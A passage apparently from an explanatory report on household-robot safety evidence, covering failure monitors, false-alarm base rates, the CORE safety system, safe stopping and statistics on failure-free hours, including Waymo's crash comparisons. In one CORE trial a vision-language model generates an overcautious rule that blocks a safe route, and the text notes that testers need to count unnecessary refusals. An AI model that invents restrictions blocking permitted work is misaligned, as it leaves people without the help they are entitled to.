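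For *SAFE*, researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a knife on a plate, on a Franka arm. They trained the monitor on ten tasks, tested it on the other three, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%. On unseen tasks, the better version averaged 78% in simulation, but no method exceeded 64% on the physical robot. The researchers attribute this to the physical tasks being more varied and their failures having less in common. On three of five benchmarks, thresholds set on familiar tasks also gave more false alarms on unseen tasks than the conformal guarantee allows.

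The main evidence here on Sentinel comes from Xu and colleagues, who reran its consistency check as a baseline. They left out the vision-language model for speed, so this wasn't a test of Sentinel as a whole. A successful run of the nut task took about 151 steps on average, but the check's average alarm came at step 352. Letting the threshold vary over the run brought this forward to step 119. The check also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for FAIL-Detect.

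On average, the best versions of FAIL-Detect raised their alarms before a successful run would normally have ended, but not necessarily before the harm. In the examples Xu and colleagues describe, the score jumps when the nut slips out of the gripper or the arms drop the hammer. People who marked the moment of failure by hand for *SAFE* found that its alarms could come early in a run and possibly before the failure. But in two of its physical examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or lost its grip. A late alarm still saves time if the object is a marker pen, but it comes too late to keep a glass from breaking.

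Like most of the trials in unfamiliar rooms, these tests scored task completion, not harm. If a monitor raised an alarm while the robot was successfully putting a knife on a plate in front of a toddler, the alarm would therefore count as false.

### Fifty-one alarms and one hazard

Suppose one task in 1,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 90% of hazardous tasks with false alarms on 5% of the others. This performance is better than any result above. In 1,000 tasks, the monitor raises on average 0.9 true alarms and 0.05 × 999 = 49.95 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true.

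If a share *p* of tasks is hazardous, and a monitor has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). This share depends heavily on *p*, so a larger share of the same monitor's alarms are real when hazardous tasks are more common.

| Share of runs that are bad | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
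|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475 | 450 | 95% |
| 1 in 4 | 263 | 225 | 86% |
| 1 in 20 | 93 | 45 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 0.9 | 1.8% |

The first row resembles the physical data for *SAFE*, in which half the runs failed. A monitor could perform very well on such data and still be nearly useless as a hazard alarm in a home. But it might be quite useful for detecting ordinary failures, because current robots' failure rates on unfamiliar tasks are high enough to fall near the top of the table.

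A robot that does 20 tasks a day would raise about one false alarm a day and one true alarm every eight weeks. Each day, across 10,000 robots, the monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 180 true ones, and miss 20 hazardous tasks. If a person spent three minutes on each alarm, the company would need about 64 people working eight-hour shifts. Owners who had to deal with the alarms themselves might soon stop reading them.

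The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. To guarantee that rate with the conformal rule, engineers would need at least 1,109 successful runs for the second step. They would also have to set the threshold higher, so the monitor would probably detect fewer than 90% of hazards.

A maker can tolerate many false alarms if each one causes little disruption. Stopping for every alarm is worthwhile if preventing one hazard matters more than avoiding about 55 needless stops, which is surely true of a fire and probably not of a broken mug. The robot could also respond to a first alarm by slowing down and checking again. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 24% of the alarms confirmed by both checks would be real, but the detection rate would fall to 81%. However, two programs that share a camera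 are unlikely to make independent errors.

### What is new to a model trained on the web

For a policy trained only on demonstrations of towel folding, "new" can mean unlike those demonstrations. "New" is harder to define for a policy built on a model trained on internet-scale data. The model may have been trained on thousands of photographs of green towels but no data on how one behaves in a gripper. Developers who can't see all the training data may be unable to tell whether a given kitchen is new to the model.

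One solution is to define novelty by the calibration runs instead of the training data, as FAIL-Detect in effect does when it sets its threshold. This definition is precise, but it counts almost any unfamiliar home as new. In the earlier example of a log in which 8% of episodes were of a new type, a monitor that applied this definition perfectly would raise an alarm in 8% of episodes, most of them presumably harmless. A robot that does 20 tasks a day would be interrupted more than once a day.

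*SAFE* looks for activations that accompany failure in many tasks, rather than counting an unseen task as a failure, because a general-purpose policy will often meet unseen tasks. In one set of simulations, failed runs of different tasks produced similar activations, and training on failures seems to have helped. The simpler of its two monitors averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on unseen ones. FAIL-Detect's best scoring method, which the researchers adapted to use failures as well, fell from 80% to 71%.

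This approach suits failures that developers can record dozens of times, such as dropped objects and missed grasps. It is poorly suited to fires and poisonings, because nobody will record 30 of each to train a monitor. The weak results on the physical robot also suggest that varied failures may not share a recognisable pattern.

It can be hard even to tell what a monitor responds to. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the camera images. Such a monitor could miss a change in the kitchen that doesn't affect the gripper.

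### The cord around the pitcher

A situation can be dangerous without looking new. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot's arm stays well clear of everything else on the table, but the cord drags the pitcher off. If the request, the objects and the movement are all familiar, a novelty score might stay low until the pitcher falls.

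This thought experiment comes from a position paper that reports no new trials, but it identifies a real gap. Tsai and colleagues add cases where the danger is invisible. A hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, and a folded cloth may conceal wet paint that the robot wiped up before an interruption. FAIL-Detect would be poorly suited to the cloth case because its score uses only the two most recent observations.

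One alternative is to look for danger directly. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that does this for robots moving around a building. A vision-language model writes rules based on the camera image, such as staying out of the area around a wet-floor sign. A second model finds the sign in the image, and the software marks the forbidden area on a map divided into 20 cm squares. A controller then changes the robot's planned movement as little as possible to keep it out of that area.

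The controller limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. In these experiments, the limit in metres per second was a quarter of the remaining distance in metres. A robot heading straight for the boundary could move at up to 0.5 m/s when it was two metres away, but only 0.1 m/s at 40 cm. If the map is right and the robot moves as its model predicts, it never crosses the boundary.

Ravichandran and colleagues compared CORE with ordinary obstacle avoidance and with a version of CORE whose rules a language model generated before the robot saw the place. Half of the tasks had a safe route. In the other half, the planned route led somewhere the robot shouldn't go, such as past a line of traffic cones.

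| System and setting | Safe routes completed | Unsafe routes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| CORE, simulation | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules written in advance, simulation | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only, simulation | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| CORE, Spot robot | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Obstacle avoidance only, Spot robot | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The physical trials used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. CORE's advantage over obstacle avoidance on the unsafe routes is far too large to be due to chance. But CORE failed in two of the 15 trials on those routes, so its true failure rate there could be from about 2% to 40%.

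The controller enforced every boundary it had, and all four failures in the 30 physical trials came from misreading the situation. In one, the vision-language model generated an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified something or put the boundary in the wrong place.

*Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) uses a geometric safety layer to check whether the routes a language-guided model proposes stay clear of obstacles, regardless of the model's confidence. This should prevent collisions more dependably than a confidence-based check because it requires less interpretation. However, the obstacle-avoidance rows in the table suggest that checking clearance alone won't keep a robot from walking between two cones.

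The chosen model also took an average of 4.1 seconds to read each image, during which a robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers about two metres. In two of the simulated failures, the model wrote the right rule too late. Another model that reasoned at length took 26.6 seconds and was less accurate.

CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee that at least 90% of trips will be safe. To calculate it, Ravichandran and colleagues used 100 images from their own experiments to estimate how often the model detects unsafe areas. They also set aside a third of the permitted risk for situations where the model can't make safe detections at all. The calculation is useful for one building, but nobody knows what share of household situations are of that kind.

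Even a perfect reading would have to be expressed in the terms available for CORE's rules, which used four spatial relations: on, near, around and between. None of them can express that a cord ties a lamp to a pitcher. Developers could add a relation for things that pull each other, just as they could add an attribute to the lists in ARGOS, but somebody has to think of it first. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a robot unable to see where the cord goes should look from another angle or ask the user, which is sensible if the robot has some reason to check the cord.

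### Stopping with a full pan

An alarm is only useful if the robot can respond safely. Robots usually stop, but stopping can do harm, as when the robot in the ARGOS example braked and spilled its soup. A robot that cuts power to its arm may drop a pan of hot oil, and one that freezes may keep holding the pan over a child.

Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment with a Franka arm carrying water. When the controller did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

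By a rough calculation, the monitor may have to raise the alarm about half a second earlier when the robot is carrying a full pan of oil than when the pan is empty. Suppose the robot walks at 1 m/s with a pan 24 cm across, filled to 2 cm below the rim. Under steady braking at *a*, the oil's surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is *a*/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so the oil reaches the rim at about 1.6 m/s². Sudden braking makes the oil slosh to roughly twice that tilt, which halves the safe limit to 0.8 m/s². The robot then needs about 61 cm to stop, compared with about 13 cm when the pan is empty and it can brake at 4 m/s². At 1 m/s, it covers the extra 48 cm in about half a second.

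Tsai and colleagues say the robot has to maintain both protection validity and protection viability. Protection validity means that the constraints in force still express the safety requirement, given the present situation and what happened earlier. It fails when a robot checks its arm's distance from the pitcher but has no constraint on pulling the cord. Protection viability means that the robot still has a workable way to satisfy those constraints. It fails when the robot correctly detects a person in its path but can no longer stop without hitting or scalding them.

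A robot's ability to correct its constraints and its ability to stop safely can affect each other. For example, a robot may learn halfway across the kitchen that its container is full, correct its constraints, and find that its planned stop is no longer safe. A monitor that scores only novelty measures neither ability, although some newer monitors estimate whether a humanoid can still stop safely.

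This makes false alarms more serious than they appeared in the base-rate calculation. If 1% of needless stops caused a spill or a fall, the monitor with 50 false alarms per 1,000 tasks would cause about one accident for every two hazards it detected. The robot therefore needs several fallbacks, such as slowing down, backing away, putting the load on a stable surface or calling a person, and must choose among them based on what it is holding.

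Putting down a hot pan is itself a manipulation task. The robot has to find a clear, heat-resistant surface and place the pan on it, perhaps in the same cluttered kitchen that triggered the alarm. If it uses the same policy for this, it relies on that policy just when the alarm has given reason to doubt it. A simpler program could retrace the last few seconds of movement or return the pan to where the robot picked it up, but neither is safe if a child has moved into the way.

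Tsai and colleagues propose that testers count safe non-completion, in which the robot abandons its task without causing harm, as a separate outcome. This would improve on the trials in unfamiliar rooms, where a robot that sat still and one that evaluators stopped for safety could both receive zero. Testers would also have to record unnecessary refusals, because otherwise a robot that never moved would rank as the safest.

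### What is left to test

A monitor and its fallbacks reduce part of the coverage problem. Whether a robot can stop safely depends much more on its load, posture, speed, footing and surroundings than on why it has to stop. With five loads, six postures, four floor surfaces and five distances to the nearest person, engineers could list and run all 600 cases for each speed. They can likewise test CORE's controller with any boundary, whether it surrounds a wet floor or a sleeping dog. The controller enforced the boundaries it had in all 60 simulated and 30 physical runs.

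Recognising the danger remains an open-ended problem. To measure how many hazards a monitor misses, testers need a representative set of hazards, which they didn't have to begin with. They should still stage the hazards they can think of. Tsai and colleagues suggest keeping the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher fixed and changing only whether the cord connects them, which would show whether a monitor responds to the danger or just to how the table looks. But a monitor that misses 10% of staged hazards may miss a different share of the hazards testers didn't think of.

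This difference can cancel most of the benefit. If the policy creates a hazard in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of those hazards, one task in 10,000 goes wrong without an alarm. If the monitor misses 60% of the hazards nobody staged, and most real hazards are of that kind, the rate is closer to one in 1,700. The policy and the monitor may also fail together. For instance, a monitor that reads the policy's activations might miss the cord if the policy's network didn't represent it.

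*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement with limited scope. A robot could combine the two, with tested limits on force and stopping as a base layer and a fallible program above it that monitors for all other hazards. Its maker could then claim coverage for the limits, but not for the program. The maker also couldn't work out the program's miss rate from the alarm log, because a missed hazard raises no alarm.

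## What failure-free operating hours can prove

A maker can count harm even if it can't list the hazards that cause it. If robots work for a million hours in customers' homes and nobody gets burned, that record covers the bleach, the lamp cords and everything else in those homes, in proportion to how often the robots encountered them. Customers supply the operational profile that test teams lack. The maker needs only the number of hours, the number of harmful events and a good reason to think that future hours will resemble past ones.

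### From clean hours to an upper limit

Failure-free hours are operating time without a harmful event of the kind the maker is counting. If such events happen at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−*λT*). This equals 5% when *λT* is ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/*T*. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in *T* hours would be less than 5%.

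A maker therefore needs about 3 million failure-free hours to show that its robots cause fewer than one harmful event per million hours. Ten thousand robots working two hours a day would reach that total in 150 days. If one event occurs, the equation becomes exp(−*λT*)(1 + *λT*) = 0.05, and the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

| Harmful events seen | Hours needed | Days for 10,000 robots |
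|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 150 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 237 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 315 |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 526 |

The maker should choose a row before the trial starts. If it plans on 3 million hours and extends the trial to 4.7 million after an event, the robot gets a second chance to pass. A robot with a true rate of exactly one event per million hours would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

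A robot also has to be much safer than the target requires to have a good chance of passing. One that causes an event every 2 million hours on average meets the target comfortably but has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an event. At one event every 10 million hours, the chance is 74%.

### Deaths, injuries and crashes

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, using the 2013 record of American drivers as their benchmark. The first row below is their result for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. The other two apply their formula to the rates they give.

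| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

The same fleet could thus show within a month that it matches human drivers on crashes, but would need more than a decade to show that it matches them on deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars are safe from fatal crashes. Measuring a rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, developers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

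A robot maker's answer depends just as much on which harms it counts. One event per million hours would mean about seven a year across the 10,000 robots, which might be acceptable for bruised hands but surely not for house fires. A maker that advertises millions of hours "without incident" should therefore say what counts as an incident. It also has to justify its target, because robots have no benchmark as convenient as the national crash statistics.

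### Three hundred hours of a rare task

The limit of 3/*T* applies to the mix of tasks the robots have done. If they spent 0.01% of 3 million failure-free hours carrying hot oil, those 300 hours alone would put the 95% limit for that task at one harmful event per 100 hours. A robot that scalded somebody on average once every 200 hours of carrying oil would have a 22% chance of completing the 300 hours without scalding anyone.

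The overall limit still holds as long as work with hot oil remains a small share of use. But if customers start frying more often and the share rises to 1%, the 3 million hours no longer rule out one harmful event per 10,000 hours from this task alone, which would mean two a day in a fleet of 10,000 robots.

More generally, the overall rate is the sum of *pᵢλᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of time spent on task *i* and *λᵢ* is the rate of harm during it. If the shares change to *qᵢ*, the new overall rate can be as high as the old one multiplied by the largest value of *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*. If the new mix includes a task that nobody has requested before, *pᵢ* is zero for that task and the old hours put no upper limit on the new rate. A robot that only moves bins will seldom be given such a task, but general-purpose robots are sold for their ability to take new requests. The Good–Turing estimate can indicate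 how often new tasks arrive, but not how dangerous they are.

Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. At the time, engineers had no measure of how demanding an environment was, so they couldn't use results from one site to predict reliability at another.

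One remedy is to estimate a failure probability for each situation instead of pooling them all, as *CUBICS* (2026) does when assessing machine-learning components. Separate estimates would show how little a maker knows about carrying hot oil, but the maker would still lack the operating hours to learn more. A fleet that spends 0.01% of its time carrying oil would need 30 billion hours in total to show fewer than one scald per million hours of that task. This would take 10,000 robots about 4,100 years.

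For a task like this, staged tests are far more efficient. A hundred robots carrying pans of coloured water for ten hours a day would accumulate 30,000 hours in a month. If they spilled nothing, the upper limit on the spill rate would fall to one per 10,000 hours. The maker still has to argue that the water and the test kitchens are realistic.

### Updates, shared causes and missing reports

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. If the maker releases a new policy every 30 days and counts only the hours since the last release, 10,000 robots never accumulate more than 600,000 hours on one version. The lowest limit those hours can support is one harmful event per 200,000 hours, five times the target rate.

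Counting the old version's failure-free hours toward the new version assumes that the new version is no more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming this even when the change is a repair, because a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. Their warning applies at least as strongly to a retrained robot policy.

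The hours must also be independent, but hours in the same home are no more independent than repeated trials in one kitchen. The maker can instead treat each home as a single observation. Ten thousand homes without an event show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.03% of similar homes would have had one over the same 150 days. But the homes must be a fair sample of future customers' homes, and they can still share a cause of failure. Every robot runs the same policy, so if one mishandles a new kind of detergent bottle, thousands could do the same in the same week.

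Lastly, the maker has to hear about every event. If owners report only a quarter of the harm, the limit becomes 3/(0.25*T*), or four events per million hours instead of one. Even car crashes often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates of the true American rates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 77 and 190 reported. In a home, the owner may not connect an upset stomach with the pan the robot washed the day before.

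Reports also need enough detail to distinguish types of error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a log that records that a vehicle's safety monitor made a wrong decision, but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

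Interventions also complicate the count. If a monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing what would have happened without it. The same applies to a remote operator who takes over from a robot. Failure-free hours with an operator's help are evidence about the robot and operator together. A maker can't use them to argue for removing the operator unless it also works out which interventions prevented harm.

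### Why aircraft software couldn't qualify by flying

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic limits of what failure-free operating hours can prove. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and they would need more than one failure to estimate the failure rate well.

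Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid long testing, because each remaining bug takes longer to find and improves the program less. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

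For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of a further *t* hours without failure after *T* failure-free hours at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 3 million failure-free hours, the chance of another 3 million is only 50%. Our fleet of 10,000 robots would have about a 71% chance of at least one harmful event in the following year. This is consistent with the earlier limit, because a rate below one per million hours still allows several events a year in a fleet this large.

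Neither result rules out the target of one event per million hours. Butler and Finelli classify failure rates between one per thousand and one per 10 million hours as moderate reliability, and their pessimism about testing concerns rarer failures. Testers in 1993 could rarely afford more than ten fault-tolerant aircraft computers, but a large fleet of household robots can collect 3 million hours in months.

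Failure-free hours again fall short for the worst harms. Suppose a regulator wants no more than a 10% chance that the 10,000 robots will kill anyone in ten years. Together they would work 73 million hours in that time, so the death rate would have to be below about 1.4 per billion hours. To show this before sale from failure-free hours alone, the maker would need about 2.1 billion of them. That would take a fleet of the same size 285 years, far longer than the robots would last.

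### Starting from a belief the maker can defend

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a feasible amount of testing can give strong assurance only to someone who already holds strong beliefs, and that those beliefs need a scientific basis. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trial, called the prior, and updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new robot, and if the trial produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor more or less made up.

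*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor specifies only part of the prior. The method can be applied to a trial without failures.

1. The assessor chooses the rate *p* that the trial should rule out and a much stricter engineering goal *ε*. She then states her confidence *θ* that the product already meets the goal, based on evidence from before the trial.
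2. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method selects the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the trial. It puts probability *θ* exactly at the goal and all the remaining probability just above *p*, where an unacceptable product is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.
3. The assessor updates this prior with the clean record. To reach confidence *c*, she needs *T* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*).

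Zhao and colleagues applied this to the 275 million miles in the RAND report, with an engineering goal 100 times stricter than the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

For a robot with a target of one harmful event per million hours and a goal 100 times stricter, the formula gives the following.

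| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free hours | Days for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 million | 38 |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 149 |
| 10% | 5.2 million | 260 |

A single event can erase the reduction in operating hours that a strong prior provides. The method also assumes a floor, an event rate below which no real machine could go. If the floor is one event per 10 billion hours, an assessor with 90% prior confidence who sees one event needs about 10 million hours, 13 times as many as before. The increase is so large because a nearly perfect robot would be very unlikely to have an event, so in the worst case, seeing one is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative.

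The whole argument therefore depends on the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, the record of similar products, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A robot's controlled stop and force limit are good candidates for such subsystems, so a maker could reasonably claim 90% for crushing injuries. It could claim far less for poisoning, because that confidence would have to come from kitchen tests whose coverage it can't calculate.

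Even a small chance that a safety assessment is wrong can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of new airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one in every 100. A passenger on a newly certified model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 on each flight, nearly all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that assessments made before operation can be badly wrong.

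Conservative Bayesian inference can also use an earlier version's failure-free hours as partial evidence for a new version. The assessor must also state how confident they are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven its 69 million failure-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the update did not reduce safety, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million.

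For our robots, the equivalent wait after an update would be about 10 days at 99% confidence and 96 days at 80%. The 96-day wait is longer than the 38 days the first version needed because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version and has a weaker one about the new. A maker that updates monthly would need to be very sure of every update.

The same formula applies when a robot moves to a new environment. If the assessor had 90% prior confidence that the robot would meet the goal, but is no more than 10% confident that the new environment is at least as safe as the old one, the failure-free hours from the old environment add nothing to the guarantee. Few people would be more than 10% confident that a home is as safe for a robot as a fenced warehouse.

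### Growing the fleet in steps

A maker deciding whether to run its robots for another three months needs to know the chance that they will harm no one in that time, not their precise failure rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how far ahead a failure-free record supports a given level of confidence, and calls this the confidence horizon.

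In the simplest version, the assessor states a prior probability that the product has no dangerous design faults. The calculation uses the most pessimistic rate of harm for a faulty product. A product that almost never causes harm poses little future risk, and one that often causes harm would probably have done so already, so the worst case lies in between. With a prior probability of 90%, a period without harm gives about 94% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be free of harm. At that confidence, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without harm could run for ten more.

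A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. If the maker adds robots at a steady rate from the start, a horizon of five times the robot-hours already logged lasts √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the months already elapsed. A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon further, though Bishop and colleagues show that it can recover as failure-free hours accumulate.

They also work through a cautious start with test cars, which translates easily to robots. Suppose a maker has an 80% prior and wants 90% confidence in each next step, which gives a horizon three times as long as the failure-free operation so far. It puts robots in 100 homes for a month, then 300, then 900. If nothing goes wrong, it has accumulated 1,300 robot-months and has a horizon of 3,900 more, enough to run the 900 robots for another 4.3 months. If it instead expanded to 10,000 robots at that point, the same horizon would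 last 12 days.

Bishop and colleagues think an 80% or 90% chance of having no dangerous faults is plausible for simple machines in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, but not for driverless cars sold to the public. For cars, they instead use confidence that the rate of harm is very low, which works as an approximation during early operation. If a robot's rate were one event per 100 million hours, this would add about 1% to the risk over the first million hours. A million hours is ample for a pilot, but the fleet of 10,000 would reach it in 50 days.

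One harmful event invalidates the simplest version of the argument, which rests on the chance that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. The method is therefore suitable for deciding whether to expand a pilot, but not for managing a mature fleet that will occasionally hurt someone.

### Evidence gathered on customers

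The 3/*T* bound requires no evidence before the first robot goes into a home, so a maker could in principle ship an untested robot and wait. Conservative Bayesian inference requires justified confidence that the robot meets a goal much stricter than the target, and the confidence horizon requires a strong case that the robot is nearly free of dangerous faults. Both therefore give the maker a reason to do its staged tests and verify its stopping system before shipping.

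All three still use customers to test whether the robot is safe. The buyer can agree to that risk, but a visiting toddler can't, and the upstairs neighbours haven't agreed to the risk of fire. Strigini (2023) observes that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet feel uneasy when the probability itself is uncertain. A pilot is meant to run while that probability is still uncertain, so the maker should at least tell customers what it doesn't yet know.

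Car makers can reply that delaying driverless cars means more deaths. Kalra and Paddock note that roughly 32,000 people die on American roads each year, and that people could not benefit from driverless cars if regulators demanded a proof that no test fleet can provide. They recommend regulations that adapt as evidence comes in. The argument against delay is weaker for household robots, because most buyers can wash their own dishes in the meantime, but it is stronger for people who can't lift a pan and have nobody to help.

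A small pilot limits the damage if the maker is wrong. Suppose the robots harm somebody once every 100,000 hours, and the maker takes a month to hear of the first case and then stops them immediately. The expected number of additional people hurt during that month is about six with 10,000 robots and 0.06 with 100.

Supervision can reduce the risk further. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of driverless cars almost always used trained operators who could take control, and then analysed what the car would have done without them. A robot maker could do the same and count each harm a supervisor prevented as an event. For 100 robots working two hours a day, one supervisor per robot would take about 25 people working eight-hour shifts. A company planning to sell thousands of robots could afford that, but the pilot would need 41 years to reach 3 million hours.

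## Fleet records and incident reports

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the distance its cars travel without a human driver and the crashes they have. Through June 2026, it counted 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At 25 mph, the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed for their test fleet, that would be about 11 million hours. Agility has reported more than 65,000 hours for its humanoid robot Digit, and the other humanoid records below are much shorter.

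### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, it uses police crash records and state figures for miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved.

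The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo reports.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on three crashes. If we treat the human crash rate as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, where it had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

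Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies to a fleet with no deaths and uses the national death rate as its benchmark.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would suit neither city. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and Waymo can't yet adjust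 for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

Waymo's researchers also had to count crashes the same way for its vehicles and for human drivers. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo compares crashed vehicles per mile, because counting each human collision only once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the underlying method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles.

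The average driver may be too weak a benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo has no mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone, but it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, which are a somewhat tougher benchmark.

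The totals pool every software and hardware version since the driverless service began. That is a reasonable way to measure Waymo's effect on road safety so far, but three serious crashes are far too few to show whether the latest release is better than the one before. The record also reflects help from remote staff, who can advise a car in unusual situations. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

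### An outside count of the same crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, compared about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places over the same period (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people typically report to police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

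For San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different periods and IIHS counted many crashes that injured nobody. But a company could truthfully advertise either number, and a robot maker could similarly choose whether to report broken bones or all collisions.

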